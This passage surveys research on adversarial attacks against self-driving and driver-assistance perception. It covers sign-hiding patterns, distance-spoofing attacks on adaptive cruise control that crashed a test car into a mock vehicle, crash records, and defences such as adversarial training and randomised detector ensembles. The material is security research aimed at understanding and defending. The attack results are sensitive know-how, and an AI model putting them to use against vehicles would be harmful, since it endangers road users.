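The number of moments is n = d/(vt), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. At 30 mph with d = 30 m, n is 20 if t is only 0.11 s. The experiments showed that one second is enough but did not test shorter times, so Wang and colleagues use n from 2 to 5 in their own illustration. With n = 5, the same hiding attack succeeds in 59% of approaches and the same appearing attack in 41%.

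As with trackers, the result also depends heavily on whether the moments in an approach are independent. If they all have the same outcome, the hiding attack succeeds in 90% of approaches and the appearing attack in 10%, however large n is. Real approaches probably fall between full independence and identical outcomes.

Wang and colleagues measured how often printed signs fooled the networks they were designed to fool, in each 5 m band from 30 m away up to the sign. They then used the formula to estimate the success rate over a whole approach. The sticker attack succeeded in 57% of frames on average, but in only 10% between 10 and 5 m away, and its estimated success rate over the whole approach was 6.6%. Attacks transferred to six other networks succeeded, on average, in 39% of frames and an estimated 13% of approaches.

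Those estimates cover whether the car ever displays the sign. To make a car run a stop sign, an attacker only has to hide the sign until the car can no longer stop. At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² must start braking about 15 m before the sign. In three successive distance bands from 30 m to 15 m, the sticker attack succeeded in 100%, 99.9% and 65% of frames. If the car needs half a second to store a sign, the formula gives the attack a success rate of about 2% over the whole approach but 73% over the part before 15 m, so the car would usually display the sign too late to stop for it.

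Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on production cars, but their results support this only weakly. None of the six patterns fooled C1, the one car without this memory, while two fooled C2, which did store stop signs. Poor transfer alone could explain most of the failures.

The prediction about appearing attacks has better support. One published design had an estimated success rate on unfamiliar networks of 12% for hiding a stop sign and 64% for creating a false one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a later appearing attack, DiffSign, on two production cars. The researchers drove past each pattern ten times and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The display showed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.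 They recorded only the display, so it is not known whether either car would have slowed down.

### What memory does for a hazard that has just appeared

A car can store only what it has already detected, so this memory cannot help it detect a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van. Stored locations are also less useful for pedestrians than for signs, which stay in place.

The same formula can roughly estimate the difference. If a car at 30 mph has 20 chances to recognise a sign over 30 m, each chance takes 0.11 s. If a pedestrian appears 20 m ahead, the car must start braking within 0.37 s, which leaves time for only three chances. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each chance would hide the pedestrian on all three in 73% of cases, and the sign on all 20 in 12%.

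This is an inference from the sign tests, which included no people or obstacles. It assumes that a production car detects pedestrians much as it detects signs, which may not be true. Many cars also have radar, which can detect a person but can't read a sign. A manufacturer may also accept more false alarms for pedestrians, or start braking before the software has confirmed a detection. Even so, the attacks' low success rate against signs is poor evidence that a production car would detect a camouflaged pedestrian in time, because any protection that memory gave in the sign tests would be missing.

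### Misjudging the distance to the car ahead

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, so an attacker can cause a collision by making that vehicle seem further away, without having to hide it. The car then speeds up to close the apparent gap.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Guo, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that made a car accelerate and hit the vehicle in front. An earlier poster, Guo, DiPalma and colleagues' *An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, demonstrated such an attack on OpenPilot in the simulator CARLA. That attack used a large pattern on the back of a truck, and a driver behind the truck could easily notice the pattern.

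OpenPilot runs on a device that owners fit to an ordinary car, and it supports more than 300 models. Its network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead directly from the camera image. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how far different attacks could shift that estimate. They used recorded videos of real drives and digitally altered the part of each frame that showed the vehicle ahead. The table gives the average error in metres:

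| Change to the image | 0–20 m away | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| CAP-Attack, designed for cruise control | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |

Random noise had almost no effect, so the errors come from the computed patterns, not from a general loss of image quality. The errors were largest within 20 m, probably because a nearby vehicle fills more of the image and gives the attacker more pixels to change. A car also has the least time to brake at that range. An error of 34 m would make a vehicle 15 m ahead appear to be 49 m away.

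Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, tested a similar attack on a 2020 Lexus NX running OpenPilot. They assumed that the attacker had already installed malicious software that could change the camera images inside the device. The software recalculated a faint pattern for every frame, 20 times a second, so that the pattern followed the vehicle ahead as that vehicle moved and changed size in the image. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 m behind another vehicle, the attack shifted the distance estimate by 16.2 m on average. On the road, it added 15.3 m on average, but the altered images went only to a second copy of the network, so the attack did not affect the driving.

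For a full test, Zhou and colleagues built a mock car from plastic pipe, attached a picture of a car's rear, and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 m away with its cruise control set to 28 mph. Without the attack, it slowed down and followed the mock car at about 5 mph, but under attack it kept going and hit the mock car.

The collision shows that the error can pass through OpenPilot's planning and control software to a real car's wheels, but a printed pattern, which cannot adapt to every frame, might not have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues suggest a screen or a projector aimed at the vehicle ahead as alternatives, but did not try either on the road.

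When Zhou and colleagues added radar to OpenPilot in a simulator, the distance error became smaller but the car still crashed. A pattern in the image does not change a radar measurement, but the software took a weighted average of the radar and camera distances, which keeps part of any error in either one. For example, if the radar measures 20 m, the camera estimate is 35 m and both have equal weight, the result is 27.5 m. A system that treated such a large disagreement as a warning could brake instead.

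### Whether emergency braking prevents the collision

Automatic emergency braking is meant to take over when the driver or the cruise control has failed to slow down. It generally relies on the time to collision:

TTC = D/(v − v₀)

Here D is the distance to the obstacle, v is the car's speed and v₀ is the obstacle's speed in the same direction. A car at 30 mph that is 20 m from a stopped vehicle has a TTC of 1.5 s. If the brakes activate at that value but an attack adds 15 m to the measured distance, the calculated TTC does not fall to 1.5 s until the vehicle is 5 m away. Even if the car immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the vehicle at 10.9 m/s, more than four-fifths of its original speed.

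Whether this can happen depends on where the braking system gets its distance data. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the possible sources in simulated drives with OpenPilot. The car travelled at 50 mph and approached slower traffic in six scenarios, including one in which the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop. The researchers added errors of 10 to 38 m to the network's distance estimate, based on the effects of earlier attacks, rather than placing a patch in the scene. Without any safeguard, all 120 runs ended in a crash.

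| Safeguard | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the false distance | 19% |
| A driver who reacts after 2.5 s | 40% |
| Emergency braking with its own, unaffected sensor | 100% |

The attack did not cause all of these crashes, since OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs of the sudden-stop scenario even without an attack. The perfect result also depends on the assumption that the second sensor is always right, but a real sensor has misses and false alarms.

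Zhou and colleagues got a less reassuring result in simulations that also included a driver who reacted after 2.5 s. When the braking system shared the attacked camera, 82.6% of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. With a separate, unaffected camera, the brakes activated in every run, but 48.7% of runs still ended in a collision. They explain that the attack closed the gap gradually, which delayed the braking until too little time was left. Their car also travelled faster, at 60 mph, and they used an older version of OpenPilot and a different simulator, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

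Very few attack tests have used a real emergency braking system. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) targeted OpenPilot's lane-keeping function, which an attacker can mislead with a pattern on the road surface. In all ten runs under attack, the car hit cardboard boxes even though its emergency braking was switched on, five times with its front and five with its side. According to the car's manual, the brakes activate only when a collision is extremely likely, which the researchers gave as a possible explanation.

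The Lexus that hit the mock car also had emergency braking, and its collision warning came 1.5 to 2.2 s before the impact. At 28 mph, a car travels 18.8 m in 1.5 s but can stop within 16.8 m if it starts braking after 0.3 s and decelerates at 6 m/s². If the Lexus was still travelling at 28 mph, prompt braking at the warning should therefore have prevented the collision. Either the brakes acted too late or they were not applied hard enough.

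Neither test shows clearly that the attack defeated the emergency brakes. Cardboard and plastic pipe may reflect radar poorly, and a braking system designed for vehicles and pedestrians may not react to a pile of boxes. Driving the same car toward the same object at the same speed, with the driver-assistance software switched off, would show whether the emergency brakes react to the object at all.

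Emergency braking systems do not always stop the car, even with a suitable target and no attack. Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026), in *Will it stop?*, tested two recent production cars in March 2026 on a proving ground in the Netherlands. The drivers approached a stationary dummy vehicle and steered away at the last safe moment if the car had not braked. The emergency brakes succeeded in 16 of 20 runs at speeds of up to 70 km/h, including every run below 40 km/h. Twenty runs are too few to establish how the failure rate depends on speed. In some of the failed runs, the car might have braked late and hit the dummy more softly if the driver had not steered away.

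The emergency brakes acted late, typically about a second after an audible warning, and quickly reached full force. Adaptive cruise control often began to slow the car earlier and more gently. It stopped the car in nearly every run, but sometimes failed at 80 km/h and above. An attack on cruise control may therefore disable the system that normally makes emergency braking unnecessary, leaving the emergency brakes as a backup that has less time to act and works less reliably at higher speeds.

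The Dutch tests also included a version much closer to a sudden hazard, in which a vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed the stationary dummy. Cellina and colleagues group their success rates by speed, so the results do not show how much harder this version was for the cars. The same set-up would suit an adversarial test that compares a patterned dummy with a plain one in otherwise identical runs. Apparently no one has published such a test, or one in which a printed pattern hides a pedestrian dummy from a production car's emergency braking system.

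The driver is the last safeguard in all of these cars. In the simulations by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, shortening the driver's reaction time from 2.5 s to 1 s raised the share of crashes prevented from 40% to 53%. Those drivers were following another vehicle and usually had several seconds to notice that something was wrong. If a pedestrian instead appears 20 m ahead of a car at 30 mph, a driver who needs 2.5 s to react hits them before braking. A driver who reacts in 1 s starts to brake 6.6 m from the pedestrian and still hits them at about 10 m/s.

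## What crash and incident records show

As of December 5, 2026, apparently no investigator has publicly traced a road crash to an adversarial example. The best-documented crashes of self-driving and driver-assistance systems have other explanations, such as a driver looking at a phone. But in several of them, the software lost track of a vehicle, detected it too late or mislabeled a pedestrian, which are errors that attackers try to cause.

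### Why the lack of known attacks is weak evidence

To identify an attack, an investigator would have to notice the pattern, obtain the camera images from before the crash, and run the car's network on them with and without the pattern. The pattern may be hard to notice because an attacker can remove a patch, switch off a projector, or disguise the pattern, as Eykholt and colleagues did by shaping their stickers to look like graffiti.

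If attacks had caused n crashes and investigators recognised each one with probability r, the chance that they would have recognised none is

P = (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 5%, there is a 36% chance that even 20 such crashes would leave no trace in the records. Nobody knows the real value of r, but crash data are often too incomplete for this kind of analysis. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had allegedly been in use. It set aside 489, some for lack of data and others because another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) lists 131 of the 956 as indeterminate.

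Tesla does not learn of every crash either. It mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag. Tesla also counts crashes by whether they set off these devices in its published crash rates, so the rates leave out most minor crashes and are not directly comparable with rates based on police reports. Manufacturers define reportable incidents differently and may under-report minor ones, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026).

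The public learns even less. In November 2026, federal filings listed three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system was reportedly engaged. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much anyone can learn from the redacted records.

The lack of known cases is evidence against frequent, repeated attacks, since a patch that made one car after another crash at the same junction would be hard to overlook. The deliberate interference in the records is much cruder. Uber listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised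 the car while it was stopped.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

That list excludes Uber's most serious crash. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with cameras, radar and lidar. Uber gave the investigators its recorded data, which they used to reconstruct how the software had labelled her:

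| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
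| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a warning sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of this time and hit her at 39 mph. Hiding attacks are usually measured by whether the object is detected, and by that measure this system performed almost perfectly.

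The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves nearly 5 m in 3.5 s, more than the width of a lane, but the software kept treating the pedestrian as a new object with no known movement. It also assumed that unknown objects stood still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

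The car was 74 m from the point of collision 3.9 s before impact. With a 0.3 s delay and braking at 6 m/s², it could have stopped in about 40 m and so avoided the collision by reacting as late as about 2.1 s before impact.

The trackers in Wang and colleagues' simulations dropped an object only after several misses in a row, but a single label change was enough to erase the Tempe pedestrian's history. An attacker could therefore defeat software of this kind without hiding a pedestrian, by using a pattern that makes the label switch back and forth. Most of the Tempe car's labels came from lidar, however, so a printed pattern might not have had this effect on it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

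Two other design choices removed the remaining protection. Uber had added the one-second hold on emergency braking because it feared false alarms. When the hold began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. If the car had braked at 6 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 30 mph instead of 39. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the self-driving software was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

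The safety driver was supposed to intervene but was looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

A car with only cameras would have had much less time to react. The pedestrian becomes visible in the forward camera's video about 2 s before impact, more than three seconds after the radar detected her. By then the car was already at the limit of its stopping distance, so hiding her from the camera for even a few more frames would have made the collision more severe.

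### Crashes into parked emergency vehicles

Tesla cars using Autopilot have also hit police cars, fire engines and road-maintenance trucks that were stopped on motorways. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 such crashes between January 2018 and January 2022. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 s before the crash. At 65 mph, a car travels about 230 m in that time and needs about 80 m to stop.

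In most of these crashes, the collision warning came immediately before impact, and emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. The cars seem to have detected the danger late in many cases, but their detectors' earlier output is not publicly known. In the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 s before impact.

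NHTSA's larger review found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or other obstacle in its path. Fourteen people died in these crashes. For 109 of the crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least 5 s in 59 crashes and for less than 2 s in only eight. These figures show a serious problem with inattentive drivers, but they provide little evidence about hazards that appear suddenly.

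In July 2026, NHTSA reported that driverless cars were also driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and it gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions, according to Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The agency's head spoke of a "clear pattern", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The detectors didn't necessarily miss anything, because a car may detect every fire engine and still fail to determine that it should stay away.

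### Flashing lights that hide a vehicle

Flashing emergency lights may themselves make a vehicle harder to detect. For *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues filmed a car with its emergency lights off and then on, using the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, and ran four common detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence in detecting the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the detector SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them.

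The glare changes the vehicle's colours in the image in time with the lights. Feldman and colleagues measured the brightness of one set of lights and found that it fluctuated at about 1.3 cycles a second, as did the detectors' confidence. The effect was strongest in the dark. In a test with a phone camera 5 m from the car, one detector's lowest confidence score was 0.59 in darkness and 0.95 in bright daylight.

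This is a real example of clustered misses. At 20 frames a second, one cycle lasts about 15 frames. If the score stays below the threshold for 40% of each cycle, the detector could miss the vehicle six times in a row, which is enough for Apollo's tracker to drop it. If misses were independent at the same 40% rate, the chance of missing the vehicle in any given six frames would be only 0.4%.

The measured losses were often smaller than that. With red and blue lights, the Faster R-CNN detector scored the car below 0.4 in 20% of frames. At the same rhythm, that would be about three frames per cycle, so Apollo's tracker would keep tracking the car. With blue lights alone, the detector's losses were very small.

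Feldman and colleagues conclude that trackers do not solve the problem, because the confidence scores fluctuated just as much with three different trackers. But a tracker can keep an object in memory while its score is low, so the fluctuation does not prove that a car would lose track of the vehicle. The researchers also had no access to Tesla's own detectors or to the footage from the 16 crashes, and they could not explain why the radar on some of those cars had not prevented the collisions.

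The lights are therefore a plausible but unproven contributing factor. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". An attacker could deliberately use such lights without computing an adversarial pattern. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme did not cover deliberate changes to a car's surroundings.

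### Glare and traffic cones

Sunlight can also prevent cameras from detecting a vehicle. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-only FSD software. The investigation covers poor visibility caused by glare or airborne particles. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to recognise that the cameras' view was poor or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

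The investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, but nine crashes among them do not give a reliable crash rate. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Tesla estimated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still active in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

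These crashes are the closest natural equivalent to a hiding attack on a camera-only car. They also show how easily an investigator could overlook a real attack. The scratched camera cover that He and colleagues describe spreads light across the image, which hides a vehicle or shifts its apparent position, so an investigator might well blame glare or ordinary wear.

On May 14, 2021, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped without hitting anything after failing to handle traffic cones on the road, and the company sent roadside assistance. Nobody had tampered with the cones. UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) contrasts this incident with an attack by Cao and colleagues, in which a car would drive into an altered cone because its sensors do not detect it. The researchers had warned 31 companies about the attack by May 20, 2021, and 19 replied that they were investigating.

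### A car wrap made to defeat roadside cameras

People have begun to use adversarial patterns outside the laboratory, but to protect their privacy. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a patterned wrap and drove it past a Flock camera. Flock's roadside cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and colour. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports that the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car. Swearingen had tested his patterns about 31 million times beforehand, but this was a single public demonstration at a hacking conference.

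Hiding a hazard from a moving car differs from hiding a vehicle from a roadside camera. A roadside camera is fixed, so a passing vehicle appears at a fairly predictable distance and angle, and one missed classification may be enough to keep that vehicle out of a search. A car approaching the Yaris from behind would record it in many frames at changing distances, and might also have radar or lidar.

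The wrap could still affect other cars unintentionally. If the pattern also works against their detectors, a driver who only wants to avoid surveillance might make their own car harder for the cars behind to detect. Apparently no one has published a test of this, and success against one roadside camera is weak evidence that the wrap would work against the detectors in cars.

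## Tests of defences: what restores detection, and how quickly

A defence helps a pedestrian only if the car detects them in time to stop. Extra computing time lengthens the stopping distance, so a slow defence can cause the kind of collision it is meant to prevent. A defence can also make the detector less accurate when there is no attack, which is nearly all the time.

In *AdROD*, Wu and colleagues tested seven defences on the ten combinations of object and pattern that had fooled an undefended detector: five published defences, a detector trained on attacked stop signs, and their own randomised defence. The table shows the range of attack success rates for each kind of object, computing time as a multiple of the undefended detector's, and, in the last column, mAP on unaltered COCO images.

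| Defence | Stop signs | People | Traffic lights | Cars | Computing time | mAP without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38–85% | 59–69% | 44–73% | 87–91% | 1 | 0.562 |
| JPEG compression | 36–81% | 57–67% | 42–77% | 88–90% | 6.7 | 0.537 |
| Smoothing sharp textures (LGS) | 41–64% | 30–56% | 17–35% | 65–67% | 1.1 | 0.472 |
| Finding and removing patches (SAC) | 38–85% | 12–64% | 6–13% | 53–64% | 5.6 | 0.558 |
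| Finding irregular areas (Jedi) | 48–79% | 33–59% | 26–55% | 87–88% | not measured | not measured |
| Masking parts of the image (*ObjectSeeker*) | 29–76% | 34–52% | 29–51% | 87–91% | 96.6 | 0.557 |
| Training on attacked stop signs | 9–19% | 65–68% | 23–48% | 50–61% | 1 | 0.539 |
| Randomised ensemble (*AdROD*) | 15–22% | 9–17% | 10–20% | 25–29% | 13.1 | 0.541 |

The attacker in this comparison computed every pattern for the undefended detector and did not try to get around any defence, so these rates are close to the best each defence can achieve.

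### Training on attacks

Adversarial training teaches the network to give the right answer on attacked images. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum is over all changes δ the attacker is allowed to make

The inner part finds the change that maximises the network's loss J, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce that loss, averaged over the training images. All the extra work happens before the car is on the road, so the defence adds no delay. In this respect it suits sudden hazards better than any other method in the table.

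Adversarial training teaches the network to resist only the attacks in its training data. Training on stop signs with patches cut the attacks' success rate on stop signs to 9–19%, but left it at 50–61% on cars. On people it made almost no difference, and one of the two patches worked slightly better, in 65% of images instead of 59%. A manufacturer would have to train for every kind of hazard and every kind of pattern, including hazards for which there are few pictures.

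Chen and colleagues measured how far attacks could shift OpenPilot's distance estimates, and found that retraining its network on a mixture of four attacks reduced some errors but created others. For vehicles within 20 m, retraining cut the average error under the strongest attack from 34.5 m to 5.8 m. Random noise added to images of vehicles 60 to 80 m away had barely affected the original network, but it made the retrained one place them 43 m too near on average, which might cause a car to brake hard for distant traffic.

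Narrow training did even worse in their tests on stop signs. A detector trained on sticker attacks had an mAP of 41% under the fast gradient sign method, compared with 73% for the original detector. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal values for different versions of the same image, brought modest gains.

Networks that estimate depth from two cameras have the same problem. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), retraining on known attack patterns reduced the share of pixels with badly wrong depth estimates from over 70% to under 10%. The researchers then searched again using the retrained networks and found new patterns that still caused substantial errors.

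### Cleaning the image

Other defences are meant to destroy the pattern before the image reaches the detector. JPEG compression discards fine detail, LGS smooths areas where the colour changes sharply, and SAC uses a second network to find and remove patches. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where the pixels are unusually irregular. All of these defences rely on the pattern looking different from ordinary surfaces, but an attacker can choose a pattern that looks similar to them.

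SAC works best on square patches with a fine texture. It reduced the success rate of a square patch on people from 59% to 12%, but a rectangular patch's rate fell only from 69% to 64%, and SAC made no difference to any of the four stop-sign attacks. The success rate of the smooth-textured stop-sign pattern rose from 38% to 41% when LGS cleaned the images, and to 48% when Jedi did.

Chen and colleagues found that protection was similarly uneven across distances. Randomly resizing and padding the image cut the average error for vehicles within 20 m from 34.5 m to 5.0 m but made vehicles 60 to 80 m away appear 21 m too near. Distant vehicles cover so few pixels that the random changes probably destroy the details the network needs.

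Another defence used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct a clean version of each image. This reduced the error at close range to 5.0 m as well, and the stop-sign detector worked very well on the repaired images. However, each repair took one to two seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 m. The simpler filters took about 20 ms, or 0.3 m of travel.

### What a certificate guarantees

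A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a given kind can succeed against it on certain objects. *DetectorGuard* (2021) certifies an object if the defence detects it correctly in the clean image and will still either detect at least part of it or raise an alert when an attacker adds a patch, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is placed within the permitted limits. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

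This guarantee is stronger than any success rate, but it is narrow. An alert signals that something is wrong without giving the pedestrian's position. The proof also applies to one image at a time, and it does not cover a scratched lens, a second patch or any other attack outside the permitted limits. The first condition refers to the clean image. Researchers have clean images in a test set, so they can count the certified objects, but a car on the road has no clean image and cannot check whether the pedestrian ahead is certified.

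The guarantee also covers few objects. According to *ObjectSeeker* (2022), DetectorGuard could certify only about 10% of the objects in COCO, even for a single patch that covers 1% of the image and lies far from the object. In a 640-by-640-pixel image, a square patch of that size is 64 pixels wide.

*ObjectSeeker* does not require the defender to know the size and shape of the patch. It divides the image along many lines and, for each line, runs the detector with one side masked and then the other. If the whole patch lies on one side of a line and enough of the object lies on the other, one of the masked images shows the object without the patch. The defence keeps boxes that appear only in masked images, because an attack may have suppressed them in the full image.

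If the patch is on the object, any mask that removes the patch also removes much of the object. This probably explains why the method gave no protection to the cars in Wu and colleagues' test. The method's many passes through the detector also took 96.6 times as long as a single pass. On the small computer that Wu and colleagues used, a Jetson AGX Xavier, that would be about 1.4 s per image, in which time a car at 30 mph travels 19 m. Even if the method proves that the car will detect a pedestrian, the result could arrive too late to prevent a collision.

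### A new set of detectors for every frame

An attacker computes a pattern for a particular detector or a similar one, so Wu and colleagues use a different set of detectors for each frame. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, creates these detectors from random numbers. An attacker may know how the hypernetwork works but cannot know which random numbers the car will draw next.

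A standard hypernetwork for this purpose would need 67 to 88 times as many parameters as the detector, depending on the detector's size. Wu and colleagues keep the original detector and generate only a small correction to each layer they vary:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

Here Θ is the b × a matrix of the layer's original weights, B is a b × 4 matrix, and A is a 4 × a matrix. A 256 × 256 layer has 65,536 weights, but B and A together contain only 2,048 numbers. This reduced the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

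The detectors must also make different mistakes, or a pattern that fools one will fool them all. During training, Wu and colleagues penalised detectors whose weights were too similar. They also divided each image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranged the pixels within each block, using a different order for each colour. The random numbers that determine a detector's weights also determine this order, so each detector is trained on images scrambled in a different way. None of the training images contained attacks.

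Neither measure was enough by itself. For one stop-sign attack with a success rate of 73%, varying the weights reduced the rate to 61%, and scrambling the images reduced it to 50%. Together they reduced it to 19.5%. Scrambling images for a detector not trained on scrambled images raised the rate to 83%.

Wu and colleagues got the 19.5% miss rate by running ten detectors and accepting every box that at least one of them found. If each detector independently missed the sign in 70% of images, all ten would miss it in only about 3%. The measured rate is much higher, so either the detectors tend to miss the sign in the same images or the scrambled detectors individually miss it in more than 70% of images.

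### Combining the answers

Accepting every box produces many false detections, and the mAP on ordinary images fell from 0.562 to 0.424. Raising the confidence threshold would remove the false boxes, but also the attacked sign, whose score is usually low. Wu and colleagues found that they could distinguish attacked objects from ordinary false detections by how much the ten detectors' objectness scores vary. The scores vary widely for an attacked object because a patch fools some detectors more than others, while the detectors tend to agree on ordinary false detections.

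Their continuous version, which runs all ten detectors on every frame, therefore keeps all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. Of the weaker boxes, it keeps only the ten on which the detectors disagree most. It then adds the boxes that the original detector finds in the unscrambled image. This brought the mAP back to 0.541 while the attack's success rate stayed at 19.5%. Without an attack, this version found 50.8% of objects, compared with 51.5% for the original detector.

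Wu and colleagues also built an on-demand version, which normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. If an object vanishes abruptly, instead of shrinking into the distance or passing behind something, the tracker continues to predict its position. After three missed frames, the software generates detectors one at a time until one finds the object near its predicted position.

### Outdoor results

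In the outdoor test, the undefended detector missed the patched stop sign in every frame between 8 and 4 m. The continuous version of the defence reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.5%, and the on-demand version reduced it to 5.8%. A detector trained on attacked images of stop signs did about as well, but one trained on attacked images of people did much worse. Both versions also worked with Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. With four generated detectors, the attack's success rate fell from 64% to 9% for the continuous version and 7% for the on-demand one.

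The defence was less effective in the third-party vehicle security challenge:

| Pattern | No defence | Continuous version | On-demand version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for higher-resolution images | 76% | 31% | 35% |
| Computed for lower-resolution images | 72% | 22% | 34% |

The percentages are consistent with 7 to 11 missed frames in recordings of about 30. Six consecutive misses would make a tracker with Apollo's settings drop the sign, but the success rates do not show whether that many were consecutive. The sign appeared smaller in images from the wide-angle camera used there than in the researchers' own test, which may partly explain the weaker result.

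When Wu and colleagues laid a semi-transparent pattern over the whole sign, their defence did better than adversarial training at opacities up to 0.3. With more opaque patterns, every detector did badly because too little of the sign was still visible.

### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers have beaten many defences by designing attacks to account for them, including, as Cao and colleagues point out, all four cleaning methods they tried against their altered traffic cone. Wu and colleagues therefore tested their defence against attackers who knew everything about it except the random numbers in use.

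Such an attacker can run the hypernetwork to generate sample detectors, then compute a patch that fools both the samples and the original detector. With two sample detectors, the attack's success rate against the continuous version rose from 19.5% to 25.7%, the highest in these tests. Another attacker tried to make the detectors agree, so that the defence would discard the sign as an ordinary false detection. This worked less well, apparently because doing so interferes with hiding the sign.

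With ten sample detectors, the success rate was only 15.3%. Wu and colleagues explain that it is harder to find one patch that fools more detectors. But the same patch fooled the undefended detector in only 22% of images, compared with 73% for an ordinary patch. The search may therefore have failed to find a good patch, and an attacker with more computing time or a better method might find one. The result is encouraging, but it applies only to stop signs and, unlike a certificate, does not rule out a stronger attack.

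### Simulated stops and the cost of computing

The continuous version takes 13.1 times as long as the original detector and reduces the rate on the Jetson from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. The on-demand version adds only 3% to the original detector's processing time in normal driving. During the outdoor attack, it took about five times as long as the original detector on average, which allowed 13.9 frames a second.

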